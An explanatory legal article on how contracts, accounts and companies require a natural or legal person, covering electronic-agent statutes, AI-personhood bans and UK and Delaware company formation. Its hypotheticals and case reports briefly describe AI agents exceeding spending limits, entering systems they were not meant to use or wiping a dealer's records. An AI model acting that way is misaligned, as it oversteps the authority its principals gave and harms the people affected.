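# Legal requirements for a natural or legal person behind contracts, accounts and companies

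## What the law means by a person, and four questions to ask of any act

Contracts, bank accounts, companies and titles to property all need a person behind them, meaning someone or something that can hold the rights and owe the debts that follow. Software can now draft the contract, fill in the bank's form and prepare the company's papers, but the law treats each of these as the act of a person and does not count software as one. The kind of person required depends on the act. A company is enough for many purposes, while others require a human being whose identity has been checked.

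The American jurist John Chipman Gray defined a person in 1909 as a subject of legal rights and duties, a definition that does not require being human. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes this as still the dominant view. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is a non-human entity, such as a company or a city, that can own, owe, sue and be sued in its own name, though some lawyers call humans legal persons too. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, prefer to call companies "fictional" persons, from a Latin verb meaning "to make", because the law creates companies and can undo them, whereas it only recognises humans, who exist anyway. A court can dissolve a company or, in unusual cases, disregard its separate legal status and hold the people behind it liable.

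The standard English authority is *Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he and his family owned every share. The company failed, and its creditors sought payment from him. The House of Lords held that the company was a person distinct from its members, so he was not liable for its debts.

A legal person does not always have legal capacity, which is the power to change one's own legal position by acting, for instance by making a contract or starting a lawsuit. A newborn is a person and can inherit money, but a guardian or trustee has to sign for it. The legal scholar Visa Kurki bases a theory of personhood on such cases, and Liebman presents it as the main rival to Gray's definition. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate powers, liabilities and protections, none of which is essential. Infants are persons even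 though they lack the power to contract and are generally not liable for their acts, while animals are not persons even though the law gives them some protection from cruelty.

A company has legal capacity but cannot physically sign anything, so someone must always sign for it. Under the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and whose acts within the authority given bind that principal. When a supermarket's buyer orders a lorryload of oranges, the supermarket owes the price, not the buyer. Agency rules belong to a wider group called rules of attribution, which treat an act as the act of a particular person.

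An "AI agent" is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. It shares only the name with a legal agent, and the law treats it as property or a tool. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that wherever the law had ruled on the matter, AI was an object and not a holder of rights or duties. When an object does harm, any liability falls on a person, such as a dog's owner, a car's maker or a driver who should have been watching. The same principle applies to what software says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the airline argued unsuccessfully that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A contract made through software also generally binds the person who put the software to work. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers of AI systems,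 whom it defines as natural or legal persons or public bodies.

Finding that person can still be hard. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it appears to have. A valid login is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a principal.

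### Non-human persons and the humans who act for them

Like companies, a few other non-humans are legal persons. In 2017, after a struggle of more than a century, New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor. The statute creates an office called Te Pou Tupua to act in the river's name. Two people hold the office, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the Crown. Alexander and colleagues say that the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the water, not the water itself.

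Hindu deities have had a similar status in Indian law for much longer. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disputed whether one of them could move the household idol to his own home during his turn to conduct its worship. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India, held that the idol was a legal entity that could sue. An idol's manager, called a shebait, ordinarily looks after its interests, but the managers were the ones in dispute here, so the court wanted a disinterested human to represent the idol.

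The law can treat many kinds of things as persons, including companies, rivers and idols, but it is much stricter about who may act. In each of these cases, it either identifies particular humans to act on the person's behalf or sets out how to appoint them.

A ship fits this pattern badly. If a shipowner does not pay for repairs, the repairer can ask a court to arrest the ship, and the lawsuit may name the ship itself as defendant. If nobody defends it, the court can sell the ship and pay the repairer from the proceeds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that maritime law personifies the ship because owners are often abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, and suggests a comparable status for AI agents whose owner nobody can find. Alexander and colleagues disagree. They argue that a suit against a thing is a way to reach absent or unknown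 owners and gives the thing itself no standing. They cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the casks acquired no rights.

English law is closer to their view, because the House of Lords held in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* that the owners are the real defendants. American courts still personify ships more, and Liebman lists ships beside corporations as things that US law treats as persons. On either view the ship has no capacity, so it cannot order its own fuel or open an account. Whoever does these things acts for its owner or operator. There can therefore be a named defendant with an asset to seize and nobody in charge of that defendant, which is a good reason to ask about liability and human control separately.

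### Four questions, and a company that buys a van

Any act with legal effect can be put to four questions:

1. Must a person of any kind stand behind it?
2. Must one be human?
3. Does anyone check and record that human's identity?
4. Does that human answer for what follows?

Suppose a small catering company buys a van from a dealer and pays by bank transfer. A person must own the van and owe the dealer the price, but that person need not be human. The company is the buyer, the owner and the debtor, and the order may come from a director, an employee or purchasing software that the company has set up.

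The law of sale also does not require the dealer to look at anybody's passport. A careful dealer may look the company up, and a lender would want to check more, but those are commercial precautions. However, a dealer in the United States who receives more than $10,000 in cash must by law check the identity of the individual who hands it over and report the payment to the government.

Usually no human is liable for the purchase price. If it goes unpaid, the dealer sues the company, and the shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they put in. A director who lied to get credit or personally guaranteed the price can be personally liable, as can a driver who later runs a red light in the van. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes in a 2026 commentary that English law also makes directors personally liable for wrongful trading, which broadly means carrying on business after they should have seen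 that insolvency was unavoidable, and that executives can face prosecution and disqualification. These liabilities depend on what a particular human did or failed to do, and being on the company's record does not by itself make anyone liable for the price of the van.

Before the company could pay for the van by bank transfer, it had to open an account. A bank in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union must, with some exceptions, identify humans who own or control a company that asks for an account. So although a company can buy the van as a legal person, opening the account usually requires the bank to check a human's identity. The completed sale alone doesn't show whether the bank did that check well. Even a perfect check would establish only who the human is, and would not make that human liable for the company's debts.

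### Where the checks come from

The bank's duty comes from anti-money-laundering law, which requires banks and certain other businesses to know their customers, keep records and report suspicions to the authorities. The checks on customers are called customer due diligence. The business collects a customer's identifying details (identification) and checks them against independent evidence (verification). If the customer is a company, the business must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. The main laws are the Bank Secrecy Act in the United States and the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 in the United Kingdom. The European Union has directives and, from July 2027, a directly applicable regulation.

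These rules are similar because they follow a common model, the forty recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF is an intergovernmental body based in Paris that the G7 countries set up in 1989. Its recommendations cover money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. FATF and its regional partner bodies assess how well countries apply them, and FATF publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. It cannot fine a bank or change a statute, and it does not check customers itself. Its influence comes largely from the lists, since banks elsewhere grow wary of business with a listed country.

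A company registry is the public office that records which companies exist and, depending on the place, who directs or owns them. The United Kingdom has Companies House, each EU member state has its own register, and in the United States each state keeps its own, usually through the secretary of state's office. Leibo and colleagues observe that a company, having no body, becomes "addressable" through registration, designated agents and a headquarters. A creditor can then find the right name to sue and where to send the papers. An entry in the register is good evidence that the company exists, but registries differ in whether they check the names of the people listed with it, and often they have not.

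### State laws that deny personhood to AI

No American court or legislature has recognised an AI system as a person, and some states have legislated to prevent it. By December 2026 two of them, Idaho and Utah, had prohibited such recognition, and Tennessee had excluded AI from the definition of "person" in its code.

Idaho acted first, in 2022. Section 5-346 of its code, which Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2026) reproduces, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The same bar covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. The first draft lacked the word "nonhuman" and had no exception for companies. Liebman recounts that the sponsor submitted a substitute within a week, apparently after noticing that the draft covered humans, who are animals, and corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The enacted text exempts any corporation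 or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022.

Utah's statute, passed in 2024, is more carefully drafted. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and "governmental entity" includes courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature. The statute also defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of a person other than an individual, so it bars giving an AI system the legal status of a company as well as that of a human.

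In April 2026, Tennessee instead enacted a law that, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The bill as filed, reproduced in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), put this exclusion next to a clause stating that "person" includes a corporation, firm, company or association.

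Some counts add North Dakota, including AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, which lists four states and describes all four laws as bans. Liebman explains more exactly that North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a prohibition, but legislators removed that language before passing it and left a general definition of "person" for reading the state's code. Tennessee's law is also a definition, though it expressly names AI. These definitions set what "person" means in statutes but, unlike Utah's law, don't forbid courts to recognise a new kind of person.

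Other bills have stalled or are still waiting. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). It did not become law, and by June its sponsor was talking of reviving some of his ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, but in November the state was reported to be unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline (Trau, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

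The most practical motive behind these bills is the worry that an AI system could become a shield for its maker, who might escape responsibility if the system could be held responsible instead. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that opposes the bills as premature, answers that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. That seems right for now, since a system that is not a person cannot take the blame in anyone's place. The bans mainly affect what courts and agencies might do later. Each is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in describing them as closing the question permanently.

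None of these laws affects an ordinary company run by software. If the catering company moved to Boise and let a program choose its suppliers, set its prices and order its vans, the company would still be a person under Idaho law and would still own the van, and the program would still not be a person. Liebman notes an objection from the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. Such companies are certainly in tension with the ban's purpose, because an AI system that controls a company gets the practical use of a legal person without being one. But the text forbids granting personhood to AI, and forming a company grants it to the company. The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI from holding corporate office. A program could then not be a director, but a human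 director could still adopt its every decision. Whether a company must have a human director is a question for company law, and for the 2026 proposals to create companies that AI would run.

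## Making a binding contract through software

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. English and American law normally require an offer, an acceptance, an intention to be legally bound and an exchange of something of value. Most contracts need neither paper nor a signature. The parties must be persons with legal capacity, but both can be companies. Contract law seldom requires either party to find out who the other is.

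The catering company's purchasing software can therefore commit the company to buying a van even if no human there sees the order. Judges explained how people can make contracts through machines well before online shopping existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at the entrance to a London car park. Lord Denning reasoned in the English Court of Appeal that the owner made an offer by presenting the machine as ready for customers, and that the driver accepted it by driving up and taking a ticket. The conditions mentioned on the ticket came too late to bind him. The machine didn't need to intend anything, because the owner had decided beforehand to deal with whoever drove up.

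Courts also judge intention by what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, and in a business deal they presume that both sides mean to be bound. A dealer who receives an order from a company's usual ordering system can reasonably take it as the company's order. It was less certain whether a company could intend to make a particular contract that nobody in it knew about, and legislators in many places have dealt with that doubt by statute.

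### Statutes on contracts made by software

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual's review.

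Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* repeats these rules almost word for word. These rules only remove an objection to contracts formed this way. Ordinary contract law still decides what the terms are and whether the parties agreed. According to the drafters' official comment, the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine.

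Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner. According to the comments, a purchase order is attributed to a person whether that person types their name at the foot of it, an employee with authority types the name, or the person's computer issues the order when stock runs low. The drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. However, they foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

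A year later, the U.S. Congress passed the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN Act), which covers interstate and foreign commerce. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable. In a 2026 review of US law on AI agents, the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the clause as leaving courts room to decide that.

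The newest text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Countries can enact the Model Law, and its Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14. The Model Law's definition of an automated system expressly includes systems that may give different outputs for the same input, so it covers today's AI agents.

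Article 7 is more precise about attribution than either American statute. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without such an agreement, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under the guide, that person is the one with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. So if a company rents its AI agent from a software firm, the firm does not become the buyer merely by operating the system. Under Article 10, a party generally cannot excuse a breach of the law or the contract just because it used an automated system.

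A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of its older model laws in an overview dated 1 September, but the overview has no column for this one, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had spread to more than 90 countries by the time UNCITRAL adopted the new text, which suggests that its successors can also spread widely, given time. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade may help. It covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and is meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Businesses can also settle attribution between themselves without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras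 Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May version.

### Signatures and seals

Some contracts need a signature. In most US states, a court will not ordinarily enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a written record signed by the party resisting the claim, so the van order probably needs a signed record. Software can supply the signature. Under UETA, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, and "person" includes a corporation. A typed name, a click on "I agree" or an automatically generated order can qualify.

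English courts also look for an intention to sign, which a person can form in advance. In *J Pereira Fernandes v Mehta* (2006), a man's email address did not count as his signature because the system had inserted it at the top of his message. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a footer with a solicitor's name and contact details counted as a signature, even though the email program added it to every message, because someone had set it up to identify the sender and the solicitor knew it was there.

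Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A legal person creates an electronic seal, which is evidence that a document came from that legal person and that nobody has altered it since. The catering company's software could put the company's seal on a thousand orders a day. Each seal would link an order to the company but would not show that a human had agreed to the order or even seen it.

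Both signatures and seals come in stronger and weaker versions. The strongest, called "qualified", requires a certificate from a supervised provider, which must verify the recipient's identity. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and came from the stated source, which is useful evidence but not equivalent to a signature. Under the regulation's preamble, a qualified signature from a company's authorised representative is acceptable where a transaction requires the company's qualified seal, but there is no matching rule that lets a seal replace a human's signature.

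For someone checking a document, a qualified signature is good evidence that a provider once checked a particular human's identity, although the certificate may show a pseudonym. An ordinary electronic signature, such as a name typed in an email, involves no identity check. Both can be valid, and under eIDAS national law determines which contracts need which kind.

### Documents that need more than a click

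The law has stricter requirements for documents that people sign rarely and may regret. A will is the clearest example, and only a human can make one. In England, the person making the will must sign it, or have someone else sign at their direction, before two witnesses present at the same time. In the US, UETA and the E-SIGN Act exclude wills, but several states have separate statutes that allow electronic ones.

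A deed is a formal document that English law requires for most transfers of land and for powers of attorney. People also use deeds to make a promise binding when they get nothing in return. An individual must sign a deed in front of a witness, who also signs. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, concluded in 2019 that the signature can be electronic but the witness must be physically present. A company usually executes a deed through two authorised signatories, or through one director and a witness. An AI agent can draft the deed and send it to everyone who must sign, but it cannot be the witness.

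The E-SIGN Act's other exclusions mostly protect people from missing something important. They include family law matters such as divorce and adoption, court documents, water and power shutoff notices, eviction and foreclosure notices for a main home, and product safety recalls. Notarisation can be electronic in the United States, but the notary still has to act. Documents of these kinds are a good place to look for a human because a named person often had to take part, while most commercial contracts have no record of one.

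### When the software gets the price wrong

Automation makes some mistakes more likely, and their legal effect depends on who made them. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 while dealing with a seller's electronic agent, section 10 of UETA lets the shopper cancel the order if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The shopper must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have had no benefit from them.

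The section does not give the same relief to a business whose own software makes the error. The general law of mistake applies instead, and it depends heavily on what the other side knew. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), a Singapore website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew that the price must be wrong.

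*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from the same court, raised the harder question of what anyone "knows" when programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that worked without human involvement. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off its own quoting program from outside market prices, and the program stopped placing orders. With too few orders left to calculate a price, B2C2's program used a fallback price set by its programmer, 10 bitcoin for one ether. That was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

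Quoine's platform then treated some customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such a price. The Court of Appeal rejected this by four judges to one. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so the court looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and meaning to profit from that, and found that he had not. The majority also thought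 that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would immediately have seen a fundamental error.

The majority's test in *Quoine* is workable for a program with a price written into it, but much harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the van, and no line of code contains its price. It seems more sensible to look at the person who deployed the agent, including the instructions they gave it and what they learned before the deal closed, but *Quoine* did not decide this. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine a party's state of mind from the system's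 design and the circumstances in which the party used it, but left the rule out and trusted judges to identify the relevant facts.

The model law's optional Article 8, on unexpected actions, is closer to Lord Mance's approach. Under it, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the person responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that this person did not expect it. Article 8 might not have helped Quoine, because it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible.

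### What *Moffatt v Air Canada* decided

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) often appears in discussions of contracts made by AI, but it was not about contract formation. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

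British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that this was negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care to give its customer accurate information, and the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission", since Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

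The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made or changed a contract, or that it was the airline's agent in the legal sense. Air Canada gave no evidence about the technology, so the tribunal knew almost nothing about it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case would be weak authority for enforcing a discount that a chatbot had invented during a negotiation.

### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

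Suppose the catering company tells its AI agent to spend no more than $30,000, and the agent orders a van for $38,000. If a human employee had done this, the company would normally be bound only if the employee had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the company allowed the employee to do. Apparent authority exists when the company's own words or conduct led the dealer to reasonably believe that the employee could place the order. An employee who had neither may have to compensate the dealer for claiming to have authority.

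Software cannot pay compensation, and UETA and the UNCITRAL model law treat it as a tool rather than a legal agent. On that view, an order the software places is the company's own act. A private spending limit is no defence unless the seller knew of it or should have realised that something was wrong. Hoppe (2026) writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that under US law a human or a company must answer for every action of an AI agent, even one that goes beyond what its user intended.

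Baker McKenzie is more cautious and draws on agency law by analogy. It would look at the permissions, credentials and instructions that the company gave the agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others. For the $38,000 van, both approaches probably lead to the same result, because the company gave the agent an ordering account and let the dealer rely on it. The results could differ if an agent meant for buying vegetables got into another system and ordered a van there. Under the agency analysis, the agent might lack authority, and even under Article 7 the company could argue that it had not used the system "for that purpose". Few US decisions refer to AI agents, and the question is unsettled.

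Existing rulings mostly concern other questions. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI recruitment screening had acted as employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company Workday, not its software. In 2026 another federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI browser agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's website, at least until trial. Customers had allowed the agent to use their accounts, but the court did not accept at that stage that their permission was enough without Amazon's. A stay has suspended the order during an appeal. If the ruling stands, an agent could follow its user's instructions perfectly and still have no right to be on the site where it makes a purchase.

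### Hidden and missing principals

If a human broker orders the van in her own name but is secretly acting for the catering company, the company is an undisclosed principal. Under common law, the company and the dealer can generally enforce the contract against each other, provided the broker acted within her actual authority. The dealer can also sue the broker. If an AI agent takes the broker's place, the dealer cannot sue the agent and has to find the hidden buyer through account details, payments and login records.

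According to UETA's official comments, a website visitor who clicks "agree" to limits on using some information and then breaks them should be bound, even if she never gave her name. The difficulty is proving who she was. Passwords and other security procedures count as evidence, but UETA attaches no presumption to them.

Identity matters more when the contract itself names the other party. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), a fraudster used a stolen driving licence to get a car on hire purchase, a form of credit in which the lender owns the car until the last payment. The lender approved the deal after checking the credit record of the licence's real owner, but did not check that the customer was that man. The House of Lords held by three to two that there was no contract with the fraudster, because the written agreement was with the man named in it, who knew nothing about it. A private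 buyer who later bought the car in good faith bore the loss.

If software acts without any principal, there is no contract to enforce. UETA defines a transaction as taking place between two or more persons, and software is not a person under that definition. A US appeals court considered a similar situation in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024). The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, which ran partly on programs that nobody could change or control any longer. The court held that these programs were not property that the government could block under the sanctions statute. It said they were not contracts either, although they are usually called "smart contracts", because there was nobody on the other side to contract with.

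Such cases should be rare for now. Someone normally deploys an AI agent, pays for its computing and collects what it earns, and the factors in UNCITRAL's guide point to that person. Similarly, under the Companies Act 2006 in English law, someone who signs on behalf of a company that does not exist yet is personally liable unless the parties agreed otherwise. A dealer who cannot identify anybody behind an order would do well to assume that nobody is behind it and ask for payment first.

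### California's rule for harm

California has a parallel rule for claims that AI has caused harm. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. If the catering company's agent wiped the dealer's stock records while ordering the van, neither the company nor the agent's developer could make that argument.

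The statute does not make the company or the developer automatically liable. The dealer would still have to prove a legal claim, such as negligence, and Baker McKenzie notes that defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. The company might show that it configured the agent carefully, and the developer might show that it gave warnings the company ignored. The statute also does not help the dealer find out who deployed an agent that left no name.

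On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. This claim concerns the company's own conduct, so OpenAI could not answer it by pointing to the autonomy of its models.

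## Forming a company

A company begins when a public registry accepts its formation papers. Because the company does not exist yet, someone else must sign them, and in both the United Kingdom and Delaware the signatory must be an existing natural or legal person. The signatory can be another company, so the signature does not guarantee that a human is involved. The two places differ mainly in what they require of whoever will run the company. UK law requires a human director who has proved their identity. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, does not check anyone's identity at this stage and lets a company manage an LLC.

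| Role | UK company | Delaware corporation | Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder who signs | Any person | Any person | Any person |
| Director or manager | At least one verified human | Humans only, unverified | Any person |
| Owner | Any person, but a human with significant control must verify | Any person | Any person |
| Contact for official papers | Registered office and email address | Registered agent and a human contact | Registered agent and a human contact |

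### Founders, directors and owners in the United Kingdom

To set up the catering company in Bristol, its founder signs a memorandum of association as its subscriber, or first member. She then sends Companies House an application that gives the company's name, registered office, email address, shares and directors, and confirms that its purposes are lawful. The company needs only one subscriber, which can be a human or another company. Being a subscriber does not in itself require identity verification.

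The Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, aged 16 or over. Before this rule took effect in October 2008, all of a private company's directors could be other companies. A company can still be a director, as long as at least one other director is human. Directors owe the company a duty to exercise independent judgement, so a human director who signs whatever a program produces may be breaching that duty.

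The founder must also name any person with significant control (PSC). Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes a PSC as someone who may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. A relative who has retired from a family business but still approves its major decisions can be a PSC.

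Since 18 November 2025, Companies House has refused to register a new company until its directors have verified their identity. An existing company cannot appoint an unverified director either. People with significant control (PSCs) have 14 days after incorporation to verify theirs, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), so a new company can trade for two weeks before its owner's identity is verified.

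### How verification works

Most people can use GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service. It is free and usually takes minutes with a passport, a driving licence or answers to security questions (Companies House, 2025). According to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026), the quickest method, an app, needs a biometric passport, but people without one can go to a Post Office.

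The alternative is to verify identity through an authorised corporate service provider, such as an accountant or solicitor whom a UK supervisor already oversees under anti-money-laundering law. This can help directors who live abroad, since they must verify their identity whatever their nationality or country of residence. The provider is responsible for its own checks. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*, a guide from an accountancy body, lists suspension, financial penalties and prosecution among the possible consequences of poor checks.

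Whichever route they take, people who pass receive an 11-digit personal code, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*. They verify once but must supply the code, with a statement, for every role they hold. The caterer is both director and owner, so she must do this twice, and Companies House reports that people in her position easily overlook the second submission. The code also lets officials link all of an individual's directorships and makes disqualified directors easier to expose.

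Companies House gave existing companies a year to comply. Directors had to supply their codes with the company's next confirmation statement, an annual filing confirming that the company's entry on the register is up to date. PSCs who were also directors had 14 days from the date of that statement to supply theirs. For other PSCs, the 14 days started on the first day of their birth month.

A verified entry is good evidence that the named director exists and has agreed to have the role linked to their identity. It is weaker evidence that the director runs the company, because the check does not cover who makes the company's decisions.

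### Penalties and the first convictions

Missing a verification deadline is an offence. Companies House can impose a financial penalty, prosecute, or refer the case to the Insolvency Service, a government agency that investigates misconduct by companies and directors. A company with an unverified director also commits an offence, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Identity verification and other company law aspects* (2025).

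*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (Insolvency Service, 2026) describes the agency's first convictions over identity verification, in September 2026. Magistrates in London fined two directors of different companies £166 and £80 for continuing to act and signing accounts without verifying their identities. The largest fine, £307, went to a director who had verified his own identity but had not taken reasonable steps to stop an unverified colleague from acting. All three also had convictions for late confirmation statements, and each had to pay £85 in costs and a surcharge.

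Fines this small would hardly deter an organised fraudster. The third conviction may have more effect on ordinary companies, because it gives each verified director a personal reason to make sure the others have verified too.

### How many have complied

Compliance was slow at first. Geary reports that by the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors, 42% of PSCs and 50% of members of limited liability partnerships had given Companies House their verified identity. Companies House (2026) explains that the official statistics count appointments, so an individual with three directorships is counted three times.

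The transition year ended on 17 November. The next day, Companies House reported that around 90% of live companies had complied and that it had verified more than 12 million appointments. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that, on 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

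Most companies evidently left verification late, but the November figures do not show how many of the directors and owners who had not verified have now done so. The June figures count roles, while the November figures count companies. The November figures also depend on the confirmation statement, so they may not cover owners who are not directors, whose deadlines depended on their birthdays.

The exercise also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs. The public register already shows when verification is due for each role, and Companies House plans to add a note to overdue entries. It has not said when the notes will start, so for now an entry without one may still be overdue.

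### Whom the UK checks do not reach yet

Companies House does not yet verify the identity of people who file documents. It first planned to start in spring 2026, then postponed this until at least November 2026, according to the law firm Clarion's *What’s next for Companies House identity verification?*. In the August 2026 update of its transition plan, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, Companies House postponed the start again, to November 2027 at the earliest, and said it would give at least six months' notice. Once verification starts, outside firms that file for companies will have to register as authorised providers.

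The delay matters for companies that use software. A director's code on a filing shows that whoever prepared the filing had the code, but the director may never have seen the document. Anyone relying on an important filing would be wise to contact the director separately.

Checks on corporate directors will also come later, though the transition plan gives no date. Under the planned rules, a company may be a director only if it is a UK entity whose own directors are all human and have all verified their identity. Until then, a search of the register can lead from a company to its corporate director and then to an overseas company about which Companies House has verified nothing, although there should always be a human director to contact.

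### Delaware corporations and LLCs

In Delaware, a human or a company can act as the incorporator of a new corporation. The incorporator signs and files a short certificate with the state's Division of Corporations, giving the corporation's name, purpose, shares and registered agent, and the incorporator's own name and address. The state does not ask for proof of identity. Many founders leave the filing to a lawyer or a formation service such as Stripe Atlas, whose terms let it use the founders' details to form the company, appoint the agent and obtain a tax number. The incorporator named on a certificate may therefore have had nothing to do with the business since the day it began.

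Delaware's statute requires the corporation to have a board of one or more directors, each of whom must be a natural person. This is stricter than the UK rule, which allows companies to be directors as long as at least one director is a natural person. However, the certificate usually need not name the directors, so the corporation may first report their names to the state in its annual report, and Delaware does not verify them.

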